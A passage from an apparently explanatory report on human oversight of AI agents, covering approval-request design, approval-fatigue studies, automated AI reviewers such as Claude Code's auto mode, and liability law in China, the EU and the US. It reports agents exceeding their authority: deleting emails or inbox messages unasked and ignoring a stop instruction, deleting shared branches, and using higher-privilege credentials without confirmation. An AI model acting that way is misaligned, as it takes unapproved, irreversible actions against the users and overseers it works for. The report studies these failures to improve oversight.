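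Undoing one change can also destroy another. If the user has added a hotel address to the agent's calendar entry, deleting the entry also deletes the address. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let someone else make a later change, and then restored the original version. This erased the other person's work every time. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit when the changes were in separate paragraphs, and left the file alone when they overlapped.

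*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and that the ability to reverse outside effects such as payments was rarer still. It therefore seems unwise to let an agent act alone just because it has an undo function. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo function by its consequences, since cancelling a call doesn't remove data that someone has already copied.

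### What should an approval request show?

Surapani and colleagues argue that a bare "Allow this action?" prompt doesn't show what authority the user is giving the agent. A user who allows a payment might also be letting the agent keep the card details, choose the seller or pass the task to a helper. They recommend showing the operation, the service that will receive it, the exact details, the kinds of data involved, the sources that influenced the request and the limits of the permission. The user should be able to approve once, narrow the permission, edit the details or refuse.

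For the flight, a good request might read: "Buy one non-refundable ticket to Shanghai, Tuesday 15th, 06:00, for 3,900 yuan from this seller. Your card details will not be kept. I chose this flight because it was the cheapest." The last sentence shows how the agent interpreted the task, so a user who cares more about sleep than about 200 yuan can correct it before the purchase.

A regulator could require some of these features directly. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, compare this to laws that require marketing emails to include an unsubscribe button. They studied 22 agent systems and identified six designs that regulators could require, each with limits:

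- The user can see the agent's reasoning, plan and actions. The stated reasoning may not be what actually led to the action.
- The user can interrupt the agent or take over. The developer still has to decide what happens to a half-finished step.
- On sensitive sites, the agent works only while the user watches. People can be present without paying attention.
- The user can write rules, including rules about when the agent must ask. An agent may misread a vague rule.
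- The user can read and edit the agent's memory. A developer could hide this deep in the settings.
- The interface shows that the agent is working in a sandbox, a closed environment that contains mistakes, and whether the sandbox is still secure. Poor measurements could reassure users wrongly.

Feng and colleagues would start with the features developers have the least commercial reason to offer, such as information about the sandbox. They also want independent evaluators to test whether each feature works as expected. Khan's results show why this testing is necessary, since an inspector who saw a "reject" button in one of the flawed frameworks could easily assume it stopped everything.

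An international group of researchers, companies and officials took a more flexible approach in a report on managing agents, which followed a scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026. The report, which is separate from the Singapore government's framework, lists human oversight as one of ten principles. Because people can't approve every action in a long task, the group recommends that they make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Between those points, people can monitor the agent, review actions in batches or use other AI systems to help.

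Under this principle, developers can relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. That is reasonable for repeated tasks of the same kind, but an agent that has correctly booked fifty refundable domestic flights hasn't shown that it can handle a non-refundable international one. The principle also leaves the choice of checkpoints mainly to the organisations that deploy agents, so it doesn't guarantee users a veto over any particular step.

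### Three designs for the Shanghai trip

The number of approval requests depends heavily on the design. Suppose the user wants only a flight, the agent makes eleven calls, and a step counts as consequential if it sends out identity details, creates a booking or moves money.

| Step | Assumed calls | Approve every call | Approve consequential steps | Set rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the rules | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
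| Read the calendar | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Search for fares | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Send identity details | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Place the order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pay | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Write the calendar entry | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total requests** | **11 calls** | **11** | **3** | **1** |

If the agent needed 20 searches instead of six, a user who approves every call would receive 25 requests, while the other totals would stay the same. With six searches, rebooking might add four calls: a search, an exchange, a payment and a calendar update. A user who approves every call would then receive 15 requests, one who approves only consequential steps would receive five, and one who relies on rules would receive one or two, depending on whether the rules allow rebooking. A European bank might also require its own authentication for each payment.

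These assumptions are roughly in line with recorded tasks. Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval policy to 1,209 ordinary benchmark runs. It would have required approval for 1,904 of the 8,761 calls (22%), or about 1.6 times per run. The Shanghai trip has three approval requests for eleven calls (27%). The runs all used one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the numbers may differ for newer agents.

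The number of requests doesn't show how well each design protects the user. In the comparison below, the advance rules allow one ticket for Tuesday the 15th, a total cost of up to 5,000 yuan including extras, and access to that week's calendar only. They don't cover departure times.

| Error | Approve every call | Approve consequential steps | Set rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to read three years of calendar entries | Yes, if the user notices the dates | No | Yes |
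| It chooses the 22nd instead of the 15th | Yes, if the user notices the date | Yes, if the user notices the date | Yes |
| It chooses a flight at six in the morning | Yes, at the order, if the user notices the time | Yes, at the order, if the user notices the time | No |
| Extras raise the total to 5,200 yuan | Only if the user sees or works out the total | Only if the user sees or works out the total | Yes |
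| A helper agent books a hotel | Only if its calls also need approval | Only if its calls also need approval | Only if the rules also bind the helper |
| The user's meeting moves before the agent pays | Yes, if the user makes the connection | Yes, if the user makes the connection | No, unless the user revokes the permission in time |

Requiring approval for every call adds eight requests but little protection. It would reveal the excessive calendar access, but the six fare searches hardly need the user's judgement. The user also never gets to approve the choice of flight directly, because the agent makes it inside the model, without a call. The extra requests could even reduce protection by causing approval fatigue.

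Rules set in advance catch the wrong date and the excessive total even if the user isn't paying attention. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a more complete version, in which a written specification sets out what agents may do, where a person must step in, and how far the system may change its own structure during a task. Separate software enforces these limits. But users have to set their rules at the start, when they know least about the available flights.

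For this trip, the best design is probably for the user to set rules in advance and for the agent to ask for approval once before any non-refundable purchase. That takes two requests and lets the user reject the six o'clock flight. The booking site may already have the user's ID number by then, so the rules should also limit which sites can receive it.

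## Does asking for approval stop unwanted actions?

Approval requests stop some unwanted actions, but people approve many that they had good reason to refuse. People refused about 60% of everyday actions that went beyond the task when these were described in plain language, but fewer than 14% refused a dangerous command that appeared among routine ones. Approval requests also can't stop an agent that acts without asking. Anthropic now has a second AI model review its agents' actions by default, which catches more dangerous actions but leaves the user with fewer decisions.

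### A simulated day with three permission systems

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which American adults from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, calendar changes and travel arrangements. After exclusions, 113 people remained.

The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for the user's tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond those tasks. It tried to call the airport to confirm the flight, add $12 travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old work timesheet, post publicly that the user was travelling, and read the user's bank transactions and private messages.

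Each participant used one of three systems:

- Some allowed or denied every action.
- Some had an automated reviewer, an AI model that had sorted the actions before the study. It let eight go ahead and referred ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach.
- Some wrote rules before the day began. They chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

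| | Approve every action | Automated review | Rules written by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points less than people with an automated reviewer. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of approval requests by about 40%, but didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

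The group asked to approve every action allowed 94% of the necessary ones, so its better result didn't come from refusing everything.

### Why did the rules protect people less?

Most of the rules postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for ten. The assistant attempted 245 overreach actions. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the automatic rules allowed 15. The other 199 led to approval requests, and participants approved 133 of them.

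Most of Yan's participants put most kinds of action in the authorised class and then authorised them. This is a problem for one reading of China's May 2026 policy, that users have the final say because they can move actions between classes.

Access to private information is the clearest example. Both attempts to read private data were overreach, so choosing "never" would have blocked them without stopping anything useful. Only ten of the 35 participants chose it, but the others couldn't have known this in advance and may have thought it more careful to keep the choice open.

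The people who wrote rules also approved 67% of the requests they saw, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action and 46% in the group with a reviewer. Their approval rate was the highest for all seven actions, including the lounge pass (61%, against 32% and 39%). This difference is harder to explain. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that a safeguard was already in place. But the comparison leaves out actions that a "never" rule had blocked, and Yan cautions that the experiment can't show why people approved more.

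Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Nearly everyone allowed the call to the airport, and a traveller might be glad of the offer of insurance. Leaving out the airport call lowers the approval rates to 32%, 40% and 61%, so the pattern doesn't depend on that harmless action. There is also some evidence that people approved things they had earlier rejected. Participants approved 24 of the 56 requests to do something they had said beforehand the assistant should "never" do.

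The study covered one scripted day that took about 11 minutes, with no real money or data at risk. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment, although the result was similar without them. The systems differed in several ways at once, and more specific rules might have worked better than four broad categories. Even so, participants reported feeling similarly in control under all three systems, so their impressions would not have revealed the difference in protection.

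### What users do with real requests

Most public data on real approval requests comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

Most commands are safe and a careful user would approve them too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for individual permissions. A user who rejects a plan may only want a small change, but the rejections show that people use a veto when they disagree with something.

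Many users turn off approval requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic plausibly interprets this as a move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. But most interruptions had little to do with agents exceeding their authority. In 32% of cases the user interrupted to add missing technical information or corrections, and in 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

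The pattern also may not carry over to consumer agents. A developer can test code and usually restore an earlier version, so it makes sense to let the agent work and check the result. Checking afterwards is less useful to a traveller whose agent has already bought a non-refundable ticket. Nearly half of the actions Anthropic observed through its public interface were in software engineering, so its data offer limited evidence about travel or shopping.

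Switching off approval requests has drawbacks even in coding. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval contributed to 80 cases and uninformative requests to 31, with some overlap. For instance, a request to run a setup script can look routine, but approving it lets the script do almost anything. The paper concludes that too many uninformative requests push people towards approving everything.

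### Do people notice the dangerous request?

Anthropic tested approval fatigue more directly with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, a research company replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after testers had seen 50 or more requests.

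The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly, because the company was replacing it. Still, the decline during sessions is what approval fatigue would produce, and the difference is large.

Yan's participants did much better, probably for two reasons. They read plain descriptions such as "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass", whereas the testers saw technical commands. The assistant also overreached in seven of the 18 actions in Yan's simulated day, so participants were often reminded that it could go too far. A user whose real agent behaves well for weeks gets no such reminders.

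People can miss errors even when they have time to check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent. The agent's solutions contained 71 errors that the automatic checks didn't detect, and participants fixed 28 of them. When participants missed an error and rated their confidence in the solution, they gave it four or five out of five 79% of the time. They spent almost 11 minutes on tasks where they found the error and less than six on those where they missed it.

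An obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors on the task immediately after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Eleven cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is worrying for consumer agents, whose mistakes, such as a ticket for the wrong date, can easily look like successes.

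Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace this problem to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites aviation research in which automation bias led people to overlook problems that an automated system had failed to flag. Earlier research found that people often overlooked or misunderstood phone permissions.

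Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add pauses that make people think, and want organisations to rotate overseers and train them to recognise fatigue. Rotation might work for a company's reviewers, but a person booking their own holiday usually has nobody to take over. Closer supervision can also defeat the purpose of having an agent. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that following an agent's reasoning too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

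### When the agent doesn't ask

Even an attentive user can't refuse an action if the agent never asks for approval. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents exceed their instructions when nothing prevents them. They built 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases. In a typical example, a user asks an agent to suggest which emails to delete, and the agent deletes some by itself.

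Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%, depending on the model, its settings and the software around it. The researchers built the tasks around situations in which agents had already overstepped, so these figures don't show how often agents overstep in everyday tasks. The researchers could also have missed some violations, because they counted only the forbidden actions they had listed for each task.

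Agents exceeded their authority at almost the same rate whether the models used low or high reasoning effort. In matched tasks, they did so more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so filtering out malicious instructions would leave many of these failures in place.

Asking the user seemed to help. Agents that consulted the user before finishing a task exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for other agents. But asking may not have caused the difference, since a more cautious agent may both ask more questions and stay within its limits. The simulated user also refused every proposal outside the task. Yan's participants approved 40% to 67% of such requests, so the benefit with real people would probably be smaller.

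The China Industrial Internet Research Institute listed this kind of behaviour among ten risks it published on 6 November 2026, calling it 越权自主行动 ("unauthorised autonomous action"). In the warning, as quoted by 人民网, an agent finds and uses higher-privilege credentials or abilities without the user's confirmation so that it can continue a task. This can trigger dangerous operations such as deletion, but leaves no approval record. A developer could therefore report that users had approved every request even though its agent had also taken actions nobody approved.

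A user's objection can also fail after the agent has started. Yan recounts a case reported by *Fast Company* in which a safety director at Meta told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction to confirm was only text for the model to interpret, and evidently no separate software enforced it.

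Before one deletion recorded in Anthropic's internal incident log, a user had asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a software project). The agent looked for matching branches on a shared server and issued a command to delete them, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. An approval request naming the server and the branches could have revealed the misunderstanding before the deletion, whereas objecting afterwards could at best help to recover the branches.

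### Fewer requests in better places

Some researchers respond that approval would work better if agents asked less often and at more useful moments. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) compared checking only at the end of a task with checking at selected points during it. Of 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks, which reduced the average time to complete a task by 13.54%.

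Their method estimates where checks will save the most time. Every check takes a few moments, but an error the user discovers late may mean repeating many steps. More checks are therefore worthwhile when the agent often makes mistakes or repeating the work takes a long time. If a newer agent makes fewer mistakes, the same calculation should result in fewer checks.

This makes sense for errors that users can correct by redoing the work. It is less suitable for deciding when to ask about a non-refundable ticket, because a mistake there mainly costs money. The risk of a rare error could justify asking for approval even if checking slows down the average task. The experiment also tested how efficiently people repaired mistakes, not whether they refused actions outside the agent's authority.

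Yan's results suggest that reducing the number of requests isn't enough to stop unwanted actions. Users with an automated reviewer received ten requests instead of 18, and those ten included every case of overreach. These users still approved 46% of the overreach, slightly more than the group that saw every action. Ten requests in a few minutes may still be too many.

Giving users better information might help more. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most products show the raw command on a single line when they ask for approval, and use richer displays mainly for plans and file edits. That could partly explain why Claude Code's users reject so many more plans than commands. Drawing on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, the Social Science Research Council similarly argues that people can intervene meaningfully only if they have enough knowledge,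 visibility and control to act before small errors become serious.

Experienced users combine approval with other forms of oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers. Besides approving actions, they set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched the agent work and reviewed the result.

Yan also proposes showing users which actions an "ask me first" rule would send back to them. If someone repeatedly approves messages to the same person, the agent could suggest a narrower rule that allows only those messages. This would make it easier for users to decide in advance, but if they had approved the earlier messages carelessly, the rule would keep allowing messages they had never properly considered.

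### Should another AI model decide?

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. In this mode, a separate AI model checks actions that could cause harm, allows those it classifies as safe and blocks the others. After a block, the agent usually looks for another way to continue or asks the user. The system returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

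In the test with 1,053 people, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It stopped 800 that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only six that it allowed. Its performance didn't decline as sessions became longer. This is strong evidence that, for clearly dangerous actions, the reviewer does better than people who have to approve one command after another.

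Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harmful actions that users hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different habits and tasks.

The software developer Simon Willison agrees that an automated reviewer is better than constant requests for approval. But Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, points out that the reviewer missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and asks for more independent confirmation that it resists malicious instructions. Outside testers commissioned by Anthropic attempted 720 attacks, and none succeeded. Willison would still prefer to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, an approach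 that doesn't depend on a person or a model making the right decision each time.

The main objection to an automated reviewer is that it makes a decision that belongs to the user. Anthropic's own results partly support this objection. In a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, the reviewer missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The user could have settled that question if asked. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

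The developer also decides how cautious the reviewer is. Anthropic's reviewer works in two stages, and the second rechecks whatever the first flags. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of real overreach and blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage reduced unnecessary blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. That may suit a programmer with backups, but someone with irreplaceable family photos might prefer more interruptions and can't choose them if the product offers only one setting.

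An automated reviewer also looks mainly for harm, while users care about much more. It might block an agent from sending the Shanghai traveller's ID number to a suspicious site, but it has little reason to block a six o'clock flight, which is inconvenient rather than dangerous. If the reviewer replaced every approval request, the traveller would be safer from serious damage but would lose the chance to refuse the flight.

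Automated review arguably takes few real decisions away from people who already approve 97% of requests. Users can also switch back to manual approval, although many people never change a default. The case against automated review is therefore weak for routine commands and much stronger for purchases and messages, where the user's preferences matter and there are few enough requests to read. A reasonable product could let the automated reviewer block dangerous actions and still ask the user about the plan and any non-refundable purchase.

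Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The decline in attention after 50 requests supports that argument for long tasks. The argument is weaker for short errands, because the people asked to approve all 18 actions in Yan's experiment blocked more overreach than anyone else.

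## Who answers when an agent exceeds its authority, and how can a user prove it?

A user whose agent buys the wrong thing usually has to recover the money from the agent's provider, because the seller has done nothing wrong. The user must show what they authorised and what the agent did instead, but the provider holds most of the records. China's Supreme People's Court has given judges ways to obtain these records, but users must generally still prove that the provider was at fault. The European Union's new product liability rules make proof much easier, but they don't cover the cost of an unwanted purchase.

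In the earlier example, the agent booked a non-refundable ticket for Tuesday the 22nd instead of the 15th. Suppose the user had asked on Sunday the 13th for a flight "next Tuesday" for under 5,000 yuan. The airline received an ordinary order from a logged-in customer. The agent's provider replies that "next Tuesday" can mean the 22nd, that the price was within the limit, and that its terms warn users to expect mistakes.

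To answer the provider, the user has to establish several facts, which no single document is likely to show.

| What the user needs to show | Which record would show it | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| What they asked for | The original instruction, including any voice recording | The user and the provider |
| What the agent could do at that moment | The permissions in force, with the time of each change | The provider |
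| Whether the agent asked first | The approval request as it appeared on the screen, and the user's answer | The provider |
| What the agent ordered | The order confirmation | The user and the airline |
| Why it chose that ticket | The search results, the agent's plan and the software version | Mostly the provider |
| What the mistake cost | The bank statement and the airline's refusal to refund | The user |

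The user has a strong case if the agent broke a limit that software could have checked, such as a ban on non-refundable tickets. If the instruction was "next Tuesday", the user can't easily show that the agent disobeyed, and would do better to argue that it should have noticed the ambiguity and asked. The case could then depend on the third record. If the agent displayed "Tuesday the 22nd" and the user pressed "approve", the provider has a good defence.

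### Is the agent's order the user's own act?

In most American states, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act attributes an electronic agent's acts to the person using it. Bao Dingyurui of Renmin University proposed an equivalent rule for China at the Fudan seminar, Ning reports. The Wuhan University article on data authorisation reaches a similar result by analogy with agency in the Civil Code, under which a representative's acts bind the person represented. The article borrows only this rule and doesn't treat the software as a legal person.

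The Civil Code's rule covers acts within the representative's authority. Under Article 171, an act that exceeds that authority doesn't bind the person represented unless that person later accepts it. Article 172 makes an exception if the other party had good reason to believe that the representative was authorised. An airline that receives the right login, name and card has such a reason, so the order for the wrong ticket will normally bind the user. The airline's position would be weaker if it had checked a signed mandate for the 15th and then sold a ticket for the 22nd.

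The analogy helps the user more against the provider. Under Article 929, someone who agrees to handle another person's affairs must compensate that person for losses caused by exceeding the authority they were given. The user could argue that the provider agreed to handle the booking. The provider would answer that it only supplied a tool. Users make the same argument when apps try to keep their agents out, and winning it may make it harder for them to blame the provider.

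Li Shigang, a law professor at Fudan, objected to Bao's suggested exception for major personal or property interests because people differ greatly over what counts as "major" and vague exceptions would make transactions less stable. A 4,900-yuan ticket might equal a student's monthly rent but hardly matter to a company director, and the airline can't tell which of them is buying. Li also wanted the exception's legal effect to be clear. The order could be void from the start, or the user might have a limited time to cancel it, and an airline would need to know which before reselling the seat.

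A fixed sum would be easier to apply than "major interests". But the seller would also need to know that an agent had placed the order, and agents that work through the user's own browser or phone often don't identify themselves.

A Chinese court has held that a chatbot's offer of compensation didn't bind the company behind it. According to 浙江法治报 (2026), a user named Liang asked the chatbot about a university, and it described a campus inaccurately. When Liang objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right and offered 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. It later admitted the mistake and suggested that Liang sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which Liang did, claiming 9,999 yuan. The court reasoned that AI can't declare an intention or act as anyone's messenger, agent or representative.

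This ruling doesn't necessarily conflict with the agency analogy, which attributes the act to the user without giving the software any legal status. But it leaves users in an awkward position, since an agent's order may bind them while its promise of a refund may not bind the provider. The difference is partly justified, because the user told the agent to order something and the company never told its chatbot to offer money.

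### When is a provider at fault in China?

The Supreme People's Court's *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* ("Opinion on trying disputes involving AI in accordance with law") took effect on 7 September 2026. Its 24 items guide judges in applying existing law but are not a formal judicial interpretation. The court's summary of the main problems lists face-swapping, false AI output, exposure of private information, price discrimination, self-driving cars and model training, but not unwanted purchases by agents, so a judge would have to work from the general rules.

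Under item 3, a person or company is liable only if it was at fault, unless a law provides otherwise. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University told 央视新闻, in *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), that this keeps companies from being blamed at every turn and discouraged from innovating. To decide whether there was fault, judges consider:

- the setting, the system's degree of autonomy, its transparency and its likely risks
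- what the developer and provider did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible
- how far the person using the AI could foresee and control the harm

The court didn't specify how much weight autonomy carries or whether it calls for more or less care from the provider. The sensible reading is that a provider should take more care as its agent becomes more autonomous, because the user has fewer chances to catch a mistake. Sun Haoliang, a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, gives some support for this in *规则转译* (2026), explaining that high-risk uses such as medicine and finance raise the provider's duty of care, but the claimant must still prove fault. An agent that pays for things might fall under finance, though booking a flight is very different from managing investments.

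The Hangzhou case suggests what counts as reasonable care. The company wasn't liable because it had used accuracy measures common in the industry and had warned users that answers might be wrong, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). Such a warning makes sense for a chatbot, whose user can look up the campus before acting, but it should count for less when an agent buys the ticket before the user can check. A provider would also have trouble arguing that it took reasonable care if it knew from complaints that its agent often confused dates and could have added a confirmation step.

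Robots, self-driving cars and other AI products with a physical form face a stricter rule. Sun explains that they come under product liability, which in China makes the producer liable for a defect without proof of fault. When assessing a defect, judges consider, among other things, the product's ability to learn and the user's control over it. Generative AI gets the milder rule because it mainly outputs digital information and doesn't directly injure anyone. The Hangzhou court similarly treated a chatbot's output as a service, not a product, as Li (2026) reports in *Can you sue AI for lying*.

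This reasoning suits a chatbot better than an agent. An agent that empties an account or deletes a photo archive hasn't injured anyone, but it has done more than supply information. A phone with a preinstalled agent is even harder to classify, because the agent's mistake isn't physical even though the phone is. A 2024 Chinese law article, *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计*, proposed a finer scale. Providers of high-risk AI would be liable without fault, providers of limited-risk AI would have to prove that they weren't at fault, and only low-risk AI would fall under the ordinary rule. The limited-risk rule would suit purchases well, because only the provider knows what precautions it took.

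The court's judges did not want to seem too lenient. People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) reports that the committee reviewing the draft insisted that companies that take the profits must also take responsibility. Still, Fang Jianzhong (2026), in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, criticises the fault standard as hard to apply.

Users may do better to sue for breach of contract, which in China doesn't generally require fault. If the provider promised to ask before every purchase and didn't, the user need only prove the promise, the failure to ask and the loss. The court also lists the rights to know and to choose in automated decisions among its basic principles, in wording that resembles the May policy on agents. A user could cite those rights to support a claim but couldn't sue on them alone.

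### How can a Chinese court get the records?

Sun says the main difficulty is that providers hold the evidence, such as the model's parameters, training logs and operating records. If a party can't collect evidence for objective reasons, the court can investigate or order that the evidence be preserved. If the party that controls electronic data refuses without good reason to hand it over, the court can presume that the other side's claim is true. For example, if a provider refuses without good reason to produce the approval request for the Shanghai ticket, the court may find that no such request existed.

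Item 17 also requires judges to explain to the parties what they need to prove, and to use technical experts where necessary. The explanation matters for a user without a lawyer, who might bring a screenshot of the ticket but not think to ask for the permission settings.

Copyright owners get more help. According to China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026), they must first show that the AI produced the disputed content and that it is substantially similar to their work. A developer who denies infringement must then prove where its training data came from and how the model was trained and operates, because nobody else can get that evidence. The same argument applies to an agent's records, but the court's rule covers only copyright cases.

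Sun also lists points for judges to check when AI-generated content serves as evidence, including the wording of the prompt and whether repeated tests give the same result. A user could give the agent the same instruction twenty times. If it picked the 15th nineteen times, that would suggest the disputed order was an error and not a reasonable interpretation. The test is much less useful if the provider has updated the model since the disputed order.

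### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Manufacturers are liable for defects without proof of fault, and software counts as a product whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. An agent on sale by that date stays under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software alone was a product. But a substantial update can count as a new release, so popular agents may soon come under the new rules.

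The user must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but several rules make this easier. Once the user shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the user may have to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

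Suppose a user asks an agent to sort family photos and it permanently deletes them. The user can show the instruction and the empty folder, which is probably enough to obtain the log. A court might also see the deletion as an obvious malfunction. The user could then claim the cost of recovering the photos, unless a free backup exists.

A traveller with the wrong ticket gets no such help, because the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any of that damage. A leak of the traveller's ID number doesn't qualify by itself either, though data protection law may provide compensation. A freelancer whose agent deletes client files is also excluded.

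For the ticket, a consumer in the EU would rely on contract law. Under the 2019 Digital Content Directive, a digital service must match its description, and if a defect appears during a continuing subscription, the provider has to prove that the service was as promised. This could help a user whose agent was supposed to ask first. But the directive's remedies are to fix the service, reduce its price or end the contract, and national law determines whether the user can also recover the fare. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

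### Has any regulator penalised a provider?

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have publicly penalised a provider for denying users notice of an agent's decisions or a way to override them. Regulators have been active, but mostly on other problems.

The law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (July 2026) reports that the first stage of China's national campaign against AI misuse dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) identifies labels on AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors as the main drivers of enforcement. An inspector can easily see that a label is missing, but would have to run an agent through a whole task to find a missing approval request.

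The filing and testing that China's May policy mentions for sensitive sectors happen mostly before anything goes wrong. In July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration announced that seven generative AI services running on phones had completed filing. A recall could remove a faulty agent, but it wouldn't refund a user's ticket. Violations of the Personal Information Protection Law can also go on a company's public credit record, which could hurt a firm that wants government contracts. But an unauthorised purchase alone wouldn't be enough, because the violation has to concern personal data.

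In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't need a law on agents to act against unfair or deceptive practices. Its best precedent is a 2014 case in which Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million for purchases that children had made in apps. The FTC alleged that Apple didn't tell parents that typing a password to approve one purchase also allowed unlimited others for 15 minutes. An agent that treats approval for one ticket as approval for insurance and a hotel would be doing something similar. The FTC would find it harder to challenge a clearly labelled "always allow" button.

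The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Both companies sell agents, so the incidents may include some in which an agent exceeded its instructions. But a subpoena is only a demand for information, and these reports don't suggest that the FTC is investigating approval requests or stop buttons in particular.

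European enforcement may also be slow. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the AI Act divides responsibility between national authorities and the Commission's AI Office, and argue that agents make it harder to tell which should act. They also doubt that governments have enough technical staff. Consumer authorities may find it simpler to act against misleading advertising.

### Can anyone trust the activity log?

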